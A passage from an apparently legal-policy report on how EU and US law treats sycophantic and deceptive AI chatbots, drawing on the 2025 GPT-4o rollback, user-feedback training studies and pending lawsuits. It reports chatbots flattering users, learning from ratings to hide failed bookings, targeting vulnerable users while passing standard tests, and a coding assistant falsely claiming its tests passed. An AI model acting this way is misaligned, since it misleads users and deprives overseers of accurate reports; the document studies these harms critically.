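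The user whose app told her to stop taking her medication might still persuade the FDA to act. Under the guidance, a product that gives treatment advice is not a wellness product, however it is advertised. The developer would argue that one bad answer does not change what the app is for. That argument would be weaker the more often the app gave such advice, but the FDA would first have to find out what the app tells users in private conversations.

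## Where does a chatbot that flatters and agrees too much fall?

A chatbot is being sycophantic if it tells a depressed user to stop taking her medication because she said how much she wanted to stop, when it would otherwise have told her to continue. It might also give the same advice because it has the facts about the drug wrong, which is a different problem. Sycophancy is hard to place in law because the same tendency can lead to an undeserved compliment, a bad purchase or a death.

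### How a chatbot learns to flatter

Developers first train a chatbot to predict text from a huge collection of writing, then to imitate good answers written by people or other models. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model answers prompts, and the developers score the answers and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the scores reflect, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

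Scoring answers by whether users like them encourages flattery. Suppose people show a chatbot their business plans and click thumbs-up more often for praise than for criticism. Training on those clicks makes the chatbot more likely to praise both good and bad plans, even if nobody at the company wants that.

Stanford Law School's *Designed to Agree* reports that in July 2026 a United Nations scientific panel described chatbot flattery as serving "to prolong interactions and create emotional attachment". Training can produce flattery even when the company has no such purpose, though a company that profits from long conversations has less reason to correct it. The company's purpose matters little for product liability, but it may matter a lot to an authority trying to show that the company pursued an aim it hid from users.

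### The April 2025 update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI later wrote that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

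The company's tests before the release missed the problem for different reasons:

- Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour gave good results, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy.
- The safety tests that could block a release mostly checked whether a malicious user could do direct harm with the model.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version.
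- Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style.

OpenAI chose the good results over the testers' impressions and released the update. The user trial could hardly have revealed the problem, because it measured whether people liked the answers, and the problem was that the answers were too flattering and agreeable.

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

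OpenAI then changed its own procedures to treat sycophancy as a safety issue rather than a matter of style. It added tests for sycophancy and promised to treat problems with a model's personality as a reason to block a release, as it does with other safety risks. It also acknowledged that flattery can raise safety concerns, for example about mental health.

A court would not have to follow that classification, but the episode could help claimants in a similar case under the PLD. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o before the update, so a developer could hardly argue now that nobody could have discovered it. OpenAI's quick return to an earlier version also shows that a less flattering chatbot was feasible, although that alone would not prove a defect.

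### What happened when researchers measured it

The withdrawn update was an extreme case, but ordinary chatbots flatter people too. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on 11,587 prompts. On average, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did.

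The prompts came from three collections:

- There were 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, which the researchers used to compare the models with people.
- Another 2,000 were posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose only posts whose authors the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The models still took the author's side in 51% of cases.
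- The other 6,560 were statements about potentially harmful actions, such as forging a former supervisor's signature. The models endorsed 47% of them.

The forum's verdicts reflect the views of one online community, though the results held up when the researchers compared them with judgments from other people. The percentages may also be out of date, because the models included GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3, and companies have since released several newer generations. PPC Land describes a Washington Post analysis, published in November 2025, which found that ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That figure is weaker evidence of flattery, because "yes" is often the right answer to a request for help.

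Cheng and colleagues also tested how flattery affects people, in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In one, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Half were meant to talk to a flattering version and half to one that challenged them. After eight rounds, people who had talked to the flattering version felt about 25% more in the right than the others and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

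The effects were larger when participants imagined themselves in somebody else's conflict, but the live conversations are the better guide to how people use chatbots. Even there, the researchers measured what people intended to do, not whether they later apologised.

Participants also preferred the flattering answers, rating them 9 to 15% higher in quality. They trusted the flattering chatbot more and were about 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Many called it objective, fair or honest.

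People trusted an answer less when they were told it came from an AI system, but the answer influenced their judgement just as much. The AI Act's duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system is therefore unlikely to protect them from flattery. A less friendly tone did not help either, which suggests that developers have to change the content of their chatbots' answers as well as the tone.

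### One piece of flattery, four results

Henrik wants to quit his job and put his €40,000 savings into a restaurant. His brother calls the plan reckless. Henrik tells a chatbot he pays for about all this, and it praises his courage and suggests that his brother is jealous. How EU law treats this answer depends mainly on what happens next.

If similar conversations convince Henrik that his family is plotting against him and he develops a psychosis, the chatbot may have a safety defect. The PLD does not cover ordinary distress, but it would probably cover his illness if a doctor diagnosed it. If he died, his family could have a claim. In either case, a court would have to find a defect and a causal link.

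If the restaurant fails and Henrik loses his savings, he has suffered pure economic loss, which the PLD does not cover. If he complains under sales law that the chatbot is of poor quality, the company could use the *Science* study to argue that flattery is normal.

Henrik would do better to argue that people pay for advice, and that a service that just repeats their own opinion is unfit for that purpose.

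Suppose instead that the company rewarded its chatbot for keeping people talking and told customers that it gave honest feedback. A consumer authority might call this misleading, whether or not the restaurant fails. It would have to show that the average consumer might have made a different choice, such as using another chatbot, if they had known the truth. People in the experiments described the flattering chatbot as objective, which helps the authority because someone who thinks an adviser is objective would probably want to know that it isn't.

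Stanford Law School sees a similar possibility under the FTC's proposed concept of output steering, because Henrik asked for advice, not a longer conversation. It acknowledges that this is an inference, since the proposal mentions neither sycophancy nor engagement. The argument would be strongest against a company that deliberately rewarded long conversations.

Finally, Henrik may drop the plan, keep his savings and stay healthy, but never make up with his brother. After a year of constant agreement, he may also find it harder to accept criticism. This slow harm to his judgement is the closest to what the experiments measured and the hardest to fit into EU law. Henrik has no illness, damaged property or lost money, and he probably thinks the chatbot has been good to him.

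A small effect of this kind could matter a great deal across hundreds of millions of users without giving any of them a legal claim. Cheng and colleagues call sycophancy "a distinct and currently unregulated category of harm" and propose that regulators require companies to test for it before release. "Unregulated" describes the slow harm well, but it goes too far for cases that end in illness or involve false advertising.

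### What the families allege

American courts have mostly faced the most serious cases. In *Garcia*, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to characters on the company's app. She alleged that they drew him into romantic and sexual conversations, and that he became dependent on them and withdrew from the people around him. The judge let her treat the app's design as a product, but the parties settled in January 2026, so no court decided whether the design was defective or had caused his death.

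*Raine v. OpenAI* deals more directly with a general chatbot. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August that year. They claim wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They also allege that OpenAI could have blocked conversations about self-harm, as it blocks requests for copyrighted material, but chose not to.

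OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the teenager's death. It told the court that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that, by his own account, he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)). The company also expressed sympathy to the family and said that the complaint quoted only selected parts of his conversations, which needed more context (OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025)).

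The 100 referrals could help either side. They show that OpenAI had built a safeguard and that it worked many times, but also that ChatGPT repeatedly detected signs of danger, so the family can ask why the conversations were able to continue.

In February 2026 a California court brought twelve cases, including *Raine*, together under one judge. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and contributed to users' psychological decline, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The proceeding's title, "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", does not settle whether ChatGPT is a product.

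The group had grown to 33 cases by 1 December (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). None appears to have reached a verdict. In July, Swift reported that lawyers expected at least 50 suits and that the litigation could last for years (*OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026).

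One of the newest cases suggests that harmful flattery doesn't have to sound like encouragement to do something dangerous. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, talked to ChatGPT about philosophy before his death. His father told KQED that the conversations led his son to believe that someone with a character like his was bound to suffer (KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*). If that account is right, a message that praised the boy may also have made him despair, and a filter that searches only for talk of self-harm could miss it.

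Other suits concern bystanders or physical illness. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself. His estate sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. A federal court let that suit continue in April 2026 (The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). The executor of his mother's estate sued separately in a California state court. A Florida pastor alleges that wrong medical advice from ChatGPT, often mixed with spiritual guidance, made him delay treatment until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*).

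### The comparison with social media

The families can point to two verdicts against social media companies from March 2026. In *K.G.M. v. Meta et al.*, a California jury found that Meta and YouTube had negligently designed addictive features that harmed young users (SCOCAblog, *The platform is the product*). A New Mexico jury found against a social media company over harm to children (Bloomberg Law, *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms*, 2026).

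The California verdict shows that jurors can blame a design for psychological harm even when users chose to come back every day. But it does not bind the judges in the ChatGPT cases, and it rests on negligence, which requires carelessness but does not require that the harm come from a product.

Flattery is also harder to separate from speech than the features of a social media app. A company can turn off autoplay without changing any of the videos, but making a chatbot flatter less changes its answers. OpenAI therefore has a stronger argument that a court would be regulating what ChatGPT says. The plaintiffs would do better to criticise choices OpenAI made before any conversation began, such as how much weight it gave users' approval in training.

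### From a letter to nine state lawsuits

State attorneys general, who enforce consumer law in the United States, raised sycophancy with the companies before suing. In December 2025 a group of them wrote to AI developers asking them to test models for "sycophantic or delusional outputs" before release and to keep safety decisions separate from revenue decisions. OpenAI replied that it shared their concerns and was improving how ChatGPT responds to signs of distress, according to California Insider.

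In June 2026 New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of 42 states. The subpoena covers ChatGPT's sycophancy, how it treats children and older people, and how the company keeps users engaged, according to *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026). OpenAI said it was cooperating (*OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, Bloomberg Law, 2026).

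The investigation could uncover evidence that users cannot obtain on their own. One question in Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025), a list that former federal officials drew up for AI companies, is whether a company has compared more and less flattering versions of a model to see which brings more growth or paid subscriptions. A company that had done this and chosen the more flattering version for profit would struggle to argue that the flattery was accidental.

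Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI on 1 June 2026, when it filed a case against several OpenAI companies and chief executive Sam Altman. The suit treats ChatGPT as a defective product and accuses OpenAI of deceptive trade practices (The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*). The complaint cites ChatGPT's tendency to say "yes" as evidence against OpenAI's assurances that it is reliable. It also alleges that ChatGPT causes "behavioral addiction and cognitive harm", according to the Florida Attorney General, so the state is trying to hold OpenAI liable for at least some of the slow harm.

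On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the states mainly accuse OpenAI of falsely calling its products safe. They treat the models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to keep them talking and make them dependent. They mention poor tax advice and damage to critical thinking alongside violence and suicide.

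The states want penalties, damages and court-ordered changes to ChatGPT (Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026)). Some of their demands go well beyond flattery and would restrict self-improving AI models unless the developer can show that the models share human values.

OpenAI responds that it has built protections for children that many other products lack, but accepts that "no system can be perfect", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It says that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users turn to it for things such as learning and finding information (Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). But these cases mostly concern the small number of teenagers who talk to it for hours, and the average reveals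 little about them. The company also wants rules that apply to the whole industry, which is fair if the other chatbots in the *Science* study flatter people as much as its own.

A misleading claim about safety may be easier to prove than a defect, because the states do not need to show that ChatGPT is a product or that it caused a particular death. They can compare what OpenAI told the public with what it knew. But as with the Italian warnings about hallucinations, a company might satisfy the states by disclosing the flattery without reducing it. The suits are at an early stage, and nine state courts could reach different results.

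### Testing whether a user's wishes change the answer

Courts would find these cases easier if they could tell flattery from ordinary agreement. A chatbot may agree with Henrik's restaurant idea on its merits, so a single conversation proves little. Stanford Law School proposes testing for "preference sensitivity", which means whether an answer changes because of what the user wants to hear.

The article developed the test for legal questions after an insurer sued OpenAI over court filings that ChatGPT had allegedly drafted. It also works for the used car. With invented figures, it would go like this:

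1. The tester gives the chatbot the car's age, mileage and condition and asks whether €12,000 is a fair price. In 100 trials, the chatbot calls the car overpriced 90 times.
2. The tester asks the same question with the same facts but adds that the car is perfect and the price seems fair. Now the chatbot calls it overpriced only 40 times. Since the buyer's enthusiasm does not affect the car's value, the gap of 50 answers is a sign of sycophancy.
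3. The tester changes a fact that should matter, for example by halving the mileage. The answer should now change. If it doesn't, the chatbot is not paying enough attention to the facts.
4. The tester repeats all this over long conversations, because a chatbot may resist the first hint and give in to the tenth.

The tester compares the answers' conclusions, confidence, cited evidence and recommendations. A developer could not pass by making its chatbot contradict everyone, because automatic disagreement also counts as a defect. A refusal counts as an answer, so the chatbot cannot pass by refusing to respond.

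Stanford Law School concludes that this test would allow someone to locate and prove sycophancy. It could certainly show that a chatbot has the tendency, and more fairly than counting how often it says "yes", but it does not establish that the tendency is a legal defect. A court would still have to decide whether a gap of 50 answers is too much, or whether 5 would be acceptable. The test also cannot make poor advice about a car a safety defect. For that, a claimant would need to show a gap on questions where a wrong answer is dangerous, such as whether to stop taking a medicine.

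The test also suits some questions better than others. What a buyer hopes to hear should not affect an estimate of a car's value, but Henrik's wishes are a good reason to recommend one career over another. A grieving person may reasonably want comfort rather than an assessment. In such cases, a tester would first have to decide how much the user's preference should matter, and reasonable people will disagree about that.

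Even so, the results could be valuable evidence. A claimant under the PLD could run the test or seek the developer's own results through disclosure. California courts can find a design defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, and once a claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to justify it. That would be difficult for a developer that knew its model failed the test and released it despite having a version that flattered users less.

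### Did the flattery cause the harm?

A claimant who proves that a chatbot flatters people still has to prove that the flattery caused the injury. In *Raine*, the court may have to decide what would have happened if ChatGPT had responded differently to a teenager who, according to OpenAI, was already at risk, and this can't be determined by testing the model.

The experiments show that flattery makes people less willing to apologise on average, but they do not show whether a particular person would otherwise have apologised. Nobody can ethically run an experiment to find out whether flattery causes psychosis or suicide, so courts will have to rely on medical experts and on the conversations.

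Those conversations are better evidence than people usually have about the causes of a mental illness. A court can read what somebody believed in March, what the chatbot replied and what they believed in June. If a vague suspicion became a detailed conspiracy theory and the chatbot supplied many of the details, the chatbot plausibly made the illness worse. The order of events does not prove this, because the illness may have been worsening anyway and changing what the person typed.

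The PLD's presumption of causation for typical damage might help European claimants, but the two sides would dispute whether flattery typically causes psychosis. The presumption seems to fit better when a chatbot agrees that a user can ignore chest pain and the user delays treatment.

OpenAI also argues that it cannot foresee everything a user will do. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, it told the court it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anybody (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). That argument is strongest when a user hides his intentions, and weaker when he has described his delusions to the chatbot for months.

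### What if users like it?

A developer can also argue that its customers want flattery. People in the experiments rated the flattering answers as better and wanted to use the chatbot again. If quality means what a reasonable consumer expects, the developer could say that its product exceeds expectations.

This defence has some force. Many people use a chatbot for encouragement, and a kind answer may help a lonely or anxious person. Someone who asks for praise of a poem and gets it has no reason to complain. A law that required chatbots to be harsh would take away something people enjoy and might discourage them from seeking good advice.

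But the people in the experiments preferred flattery while believing it was an honest opinion. Henrik might feel differently if he learned that the chatbot would have told his brother, just as warmly, that Henrik was being unreasonable. A company could test this by letting users choose between an encouraging mode and a critical one, both clearly explained. If people still chose encouragement, the argument that the chatbot misled them would be much weaker.

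Users' preferences also carry less weight in product liability, where the test is the safety people are entitled to expect. Many drivers dislike the seat belt chime, but their dislike would not excuse a carmaker for removing it. Users also cannot consent on behalf of others, such as Soelberg's mother, who gained nothing from what ChatGPT told her son.

### A federal bill that would treat AI as a product

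The AI LEAD Act, a bipartisan bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would settle some of these disputes. It would define AI systems as products in federal law, so a developer could no longer defeat a claim by arguing that its chatbot is a service. People harmed could sue over a defective design, a missing warning or a broken promise about the product, and so could federal and state attorneys general. The bill counts emotional distress as harm, so it could cover some injuries that fall below the PLD's medical threshold.

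Plaintiffs would still have to prove that flattery caused the harm. Companies could also still argue that the First Amendment bars courts from holding them liable for what a chatbot says.

Congress does not appear to have passed the bill, which went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. If it is still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

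## Where does an AI system that deceives its user fall?

Ingrid pays €20 a month for a coding assistant, an AI agent that writes programs and can run them on her computer. She asks it for a program that sorts her family photographs and deletes the duplicates, and tells it to test the program before she uses it. The testing software fails to start, but the assistant tells her that all 40 tests passed.

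Nobody at the company told the assistant to say this. It may be a hallucination, or the assistant may have learned in training that users give better ratings when they hear that the tests passed. Ingrid cannot tell which from the message.

### Three kinds of deception

People use "AI deception" for three different things:

- **A company lies about its AI.** The FTC's case against DoNotPay, which advertised a robot lawyer it had allegedly never tested, was of this kind.
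- **A company uses AI to deceive.** A car dealer instructs its chatbot to tell hesitant buyers that another customer is about to sign.
- **A model deceives although nobody asked it to.** The dealer only rewards its chatbot for sales, and the chatbot learns in training that inventing a rival buyer produces them.

False advertising rules apply to AI products much as they do to other products. A dealer who scripts a lie for an AI system to tell is as responsible for it as if a salesman had told it. Deception that nobody prompted is harder to deal with, because most of the rules concern what companies do and nobody at the company decided to lie, even though the buyer gets the same message.

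Calling this deception does not mean that the model has intentions like a person's. A pattern in the mistakes can help distinguish deception from hallucination. An assistant that made random mistakes would sometimes report a failure when the tests had passed. If nearly all its mistakes make its work look better, training has probably encouraged them. The pattern is not conclusive, because the text a model learns from may contain more reports of success than of failure.

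### Bookings that never went through

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) shows how a model can learn to lie about its work. The researchers trained a small version of Meta's Llama 3 on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other AI models. In one of the four settings, a user wanted to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. The user tended to give a bad rating if the chatbot mentioned the error.

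The chatbot behaved well at first, but within a few rounds of training it learned to hide that a booking had failed. Sometimes it told the user the booking had gone through. At other times it questioned whether the user should travel at all, citing the weather, for example, or asked for more details as if nothing had gone wrong.

In another setting, users discussed harmful things they wanted to do, such as taking drugs. The researchers made only 2% of them likely to reward encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background information and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

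This makes such behaviour hard to find from outside. Suppose an authority tests a chatbot with 30 randomly chosen user profiles, and 2% of all profiles trigger the harmful behaviour. The chance that none of the 30 triggers it is 0.98<sup>30</sup>, or about 55%, so the chatbot would probably pass.

Standard tests for sycophancy and offensive language often showed little or no change after the harmful training. The researchers also tried having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the false confirmations, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect.

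No real people took part, and the researchers designed the settings to give deception an advantage. The study therefore shows that training can produce deception nobody asked for, but not how often this happens in commercial products.

In August 2025, OpenAI reported that about 4.8% of its o3 model's responses in typical ChatGPT conversations were deceptive, for example because the model claimed to have done something it had not. The rate for the newer GPT-5, when it reasoned before answering, was 2.1%. OpenAI also removed the images from a set of questions about images, and o3 still answered confidently 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. Both models are now well behind the best ones, so these rates may not describe current products.

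### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Whether deception harms people depends partly on how much it influences them. The best evidence from everyday use concerns a chatbot that followed secret instructions, so it bears on companies that use AI to deceive. In 2026, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, recruited registered voters from three American states to use a chatbot they had built. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 participants into three groups for another eight weeks:

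- One group's chatbot argued against the user's opinion on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.
- Another group used the ordinary chatbot.
- The remaining group also used the ordinary chatbot, but at the end had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their opinion.

The covert arguments moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. The 1-point estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, although a more detailed scale showed a small effect.

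One reason is that the subject rarely came up. After five weeks only a third of the covert group had encountered it, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page. Even then, 40% never encountered the subject. People in the covert group also found their chatbot slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation right afterwards, before it could fade. Still, the results are reassuring about the risk of companies slipping political arguments into conversations on other subjects.

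They are much less reassuring about Ingrid's assistant. The participants already had opinions about basic income, which the chatbot mentioned in passing. Ingrid, by contrast, asked for tests, has no reason to think they failed, and will act on the answer within minutes.

### Whose statement is it?

The 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices covers acts, omissions and statements by a trader that are directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product. Ingrid's provider could therefore argue that the model, not the provider, produced the false test report.

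That argument will probably fail, because the company sells the assistant's replies as its service, under its own name. Air Canada made a similar argument in *Moffatt* and lost, and the Court of Justice's ruling on the Hungarian cable company shows that a practice can be misleading without intent.

Responsibility is harder to assign when two companies are involved. If a dealer licenses a sales chatbot that invents rival buyers, the lie appears on the dealer's website and helps sell the dealer's cars, so an authority would naturally start with the dealer. But the dealer may only be able to change the chatbot's instructions or switch it off. The developer could retrain the model, but it licensed the chatbot to a business and may never have dealt with a consumer.

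### Does the lie affect a purchase?

A misleading practice also has to be likely to affect a transactional decision. This is easy to show in the dealer's case, because the invented rival pushes people to buy a car.

Ingrid has already bought her subscription, but keeping it is a transactional decision, and so is using her rights under the contract. Running a program on her own photographs is not one. Because the assistant's lie hides that it skipped the tests, she is less likely to complain, ask for some of her money back or cancel.

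An authority could use this reasoning against an assistant that often invents test results. A rare fault would be harder to challenge this way, because the average consumer might not cancel a useful subscription over one false report in a thousand.

The directive protects only consumers, so it does not cover a freelance programmer who receives the same message. This is a serious gap for coding assistants, because many people use them for work.

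### What "purposefully" means in the AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act refers to persons, not consumers, so it also protects people at work. It bans companies from selling or using an AI system that deploys "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" if these conditions are met:

- The technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
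- It causes them to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher.

Under recital 29, the company does not have to intend harm. It also does not have to intend to change people's decisions, as long as the technique has that effect. But the word "purposefully" suggests that somebody must at least have meant to use a deceptive technique. On that reading, a dealer who scripts the lie about the invented rival may break the ban, while one whose chatbot learned the same lie from its rewards does not.

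In its February 2025 guidelines on prohibited AI practices, the European Commission describes deceptive techniques more broadly, as presenting false or misleading information with the objective or the effect of deceiving people. It also recognises that a system can learn to manipulate people without its provider intending this, either from its training data or by finding ways to game human feedback. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained learned to manipulate people by gaming human feedback.

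Under this reading, the word "purposefully" could still separate techniques that serve a goal from random errors, so it would not necessarily be redundant. An assistant that invents test results because training rewarded good news would fall under the ban, if the other conditions were met, while one that occasionally misread a test log would not. Courts may still hesitate to read the ban broadly because the fines are so high.

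That reading seems sensible, though not the most natural, and Recital 29 gives it some support. The recital warns against presuming an intention to distort behaviour when the distortion comes from factors outside the AI system that the company could neither foresee nor control. Training rewards that the company chose itself are hardly an outside factor. But the guidelines do not bind the courts, so the Court of Justice may have to settle what the word means.

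### How much harm is significant?

Article 5 leaves out many lies even on the broad reading. Under Recital 29, harm to physical health, mental health or financial interests counts only if it is important enough. Relevant factors under the guidelines include how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it can be reversed.

Losing family photographs is irreversible, but one person's loss might not be significant enough. Paying €500 too much for a car because of the invented rival probably isn't significant either, though an authority could point to the same lie on hundreds of dealers' websites. The case would be much clearer if a programmer relied on a false test report for software that calculates medicine doses. Harm only has to be reasonably likely, so an authority would not have to wait until a patient received the wrong dose.

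Covert political persuasion is difficult for another reason. An average shift of 1 percentage point, as in the experiment by Velez and colleagues, does not show which people decided differently because of the chatbot. It would also be hard to say what significant harm a person suffers by changing their mind about basic income.

### If the photographs are gone

Suppose Ingrid runs the program and it deletes the only copies of her photographs. She did not use them for work, so the PLD covers the damage. She does not have to prove that the assistant deceived her or explain why it gave a false report, but she must show that the assistant was defective.

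She might not need to rely on the lie, because the assistant also wrote the program that destroyed the files. If she argues that this program made the assistant unsafe, the lie still helps her in two ways. If the company says she was careless to run an untested program, she can reply that the assistant told her it was tested. The lie also explains why she ran the program, which matters because the European Law Institute expects causation to be an obstacle when software only prompts a person to act. That obstacle would largely disappear if the assistant had run the program itself.

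If the program merely fails to work and Ingrid pays a programmer €400 to repair it, she has no claim under the PLD, because the €400 is pure economic loss. She may still have a quality claim against the company she pays for the assistant. An assistant that often reports tests it never ran is hardly fit for writing software, and customers can reasonably expect its reports about its own work to be true.

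A false report can also make such a claim harder to prove, because Ingrid may not discover the fault for months, and by then she may no longer have a record of what the assistant did.

### What did the company know?

Intent matters less in these laws than one might expect, but a company's knowledge can still matter a great deal. If its engineers discover that the assistant invents test results and the company keeps selling it unchanged, an authority could more easily argue that the deception was purposeful.

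Georgetown Law's list of questions for AI companies about sycophancy suggests where to look for this knowledge. The questions cover what internal testing showed before a release, what users complained about, what the company's own testers reported and how the company responded. An authority could ask the same questions about false test reports.

The company would find it hard to claim ignorance in Ingrid's case. A coding assistant normally sends commands to other software, which can record them. The company could compare those records with what the assistant tells its users and look for tests it reported but never ran. It could also show users the test results directly, rather than only the assistant's summary. A lie about a rival buyer is harder to detect automatically, unless the chatbot has access to the dealer's sales records.

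Under the 2005 directive, authorities can already require a trader to prove that a factual claim is accurate, and can treat the claim as inaccurate if the trader does not. This power is useful when an assistant claims that 40 tests passed, but less useful when it leaves something out, because there is no claim to check.

A policy brief by the DSA Observatory (2026) would go further, arguing that companies can hide unfair practices in the design of a digital service. It would require traders to explain any signs of such a practice and disclose the relevant evidence. This would suit unprompted deception, since an authority could start from a suspicious pattern in the answers without knowing what in the training had caused it. It could also burden companies whose models had only made a series of bad guesses, depending on how strong the signs had to be.

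### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act*, a regulation to replace the 2005 directive. It would keep the substance of the existing rules on misleading practices, so the questions about attribution and purchases would remain. But it would also add rules for digital markets, several of which could affect deceptive AI.

Article 10 would ban online interfaces that traders design, organise or operate in a way likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. It would cover every trader with an online interface, whereas a similar rule in the Digital Services Act applies only to online platforms, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

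The words "likely to" would help an authority in cases of unprompted deception, because it would not have to show that anyone meant to deceive. It is less clear whether a sentence generated by a model is part of an interface. The usual targets are features such as misleading buttons and menus, and a company could argue that it designed the chat window but not each reply. But a chatbot's interface is almost entirely its replies, and the company operates the system that produces them.

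The proposal would also write into law that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*). The Commission's guidance already treats it as one, but that guidance does not bind courts. The change would help Ingrid, whose assistant's false reports make her less likely to stop using it. It could also matter when a companion chatbot tells its user it lay awake worrying about her, if that lie keeps her talking.

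Article 26 deals with AI agents that can conclude contracts for consumers. On first use, consumers would choose whether to confirm every purchase, only some (such as those above a certain price), or none. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an article by the law firm William Fry, describes the rule on conflicts of interest as the sharpest part. If the agent's provider receives payment for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest, the agent must disclose this and ask for confirmation, even if the user has chosen not to confirm purchases. Article 26 does not apply to financial services.

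This rule works well against a company that secretly uses an agent to sell whatever earns it the most. It would do much less about deception that a model learns in training. A provider that earns no commission has nothing to disclose, but its agent might still learn to steer people away from purchases that are difficult to complete. And if an agent claims to have booked a flight when the booking failed, a right to confirm the contract doesn't help because there is no contract.

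Enforcement would change more clearly. The Commission could investigate some widespread infringements itself and fine companies up to 6% of their annual worldwide turnover. Central enforcement makes sense for an AI assistant that behaves the same way in all 27 member states, because each national authority might see only a few complaints.

The technology industry group CCIA objects that the proposal overlaps with existing EU law, in Peters (2026), *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules*. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes much of the proposal in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026) but argues that it still leaves too much of the work to users. The Commission estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion a year in harm to consumers, including lost time.

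For deceptive AI, the complaint about users seems more important. Asking people to confirm a purchase protects them only if what the agent tells them is true, and they usually can't check.

As of mid-November 2026, neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents the member states, had taken a position on the proposal. The new rules would apply 12 months after they enter into force, so they cannot protect anyone before December 2027, and negotiations will probably delay them further.

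## Who pays when an AI system causes only financial loss?

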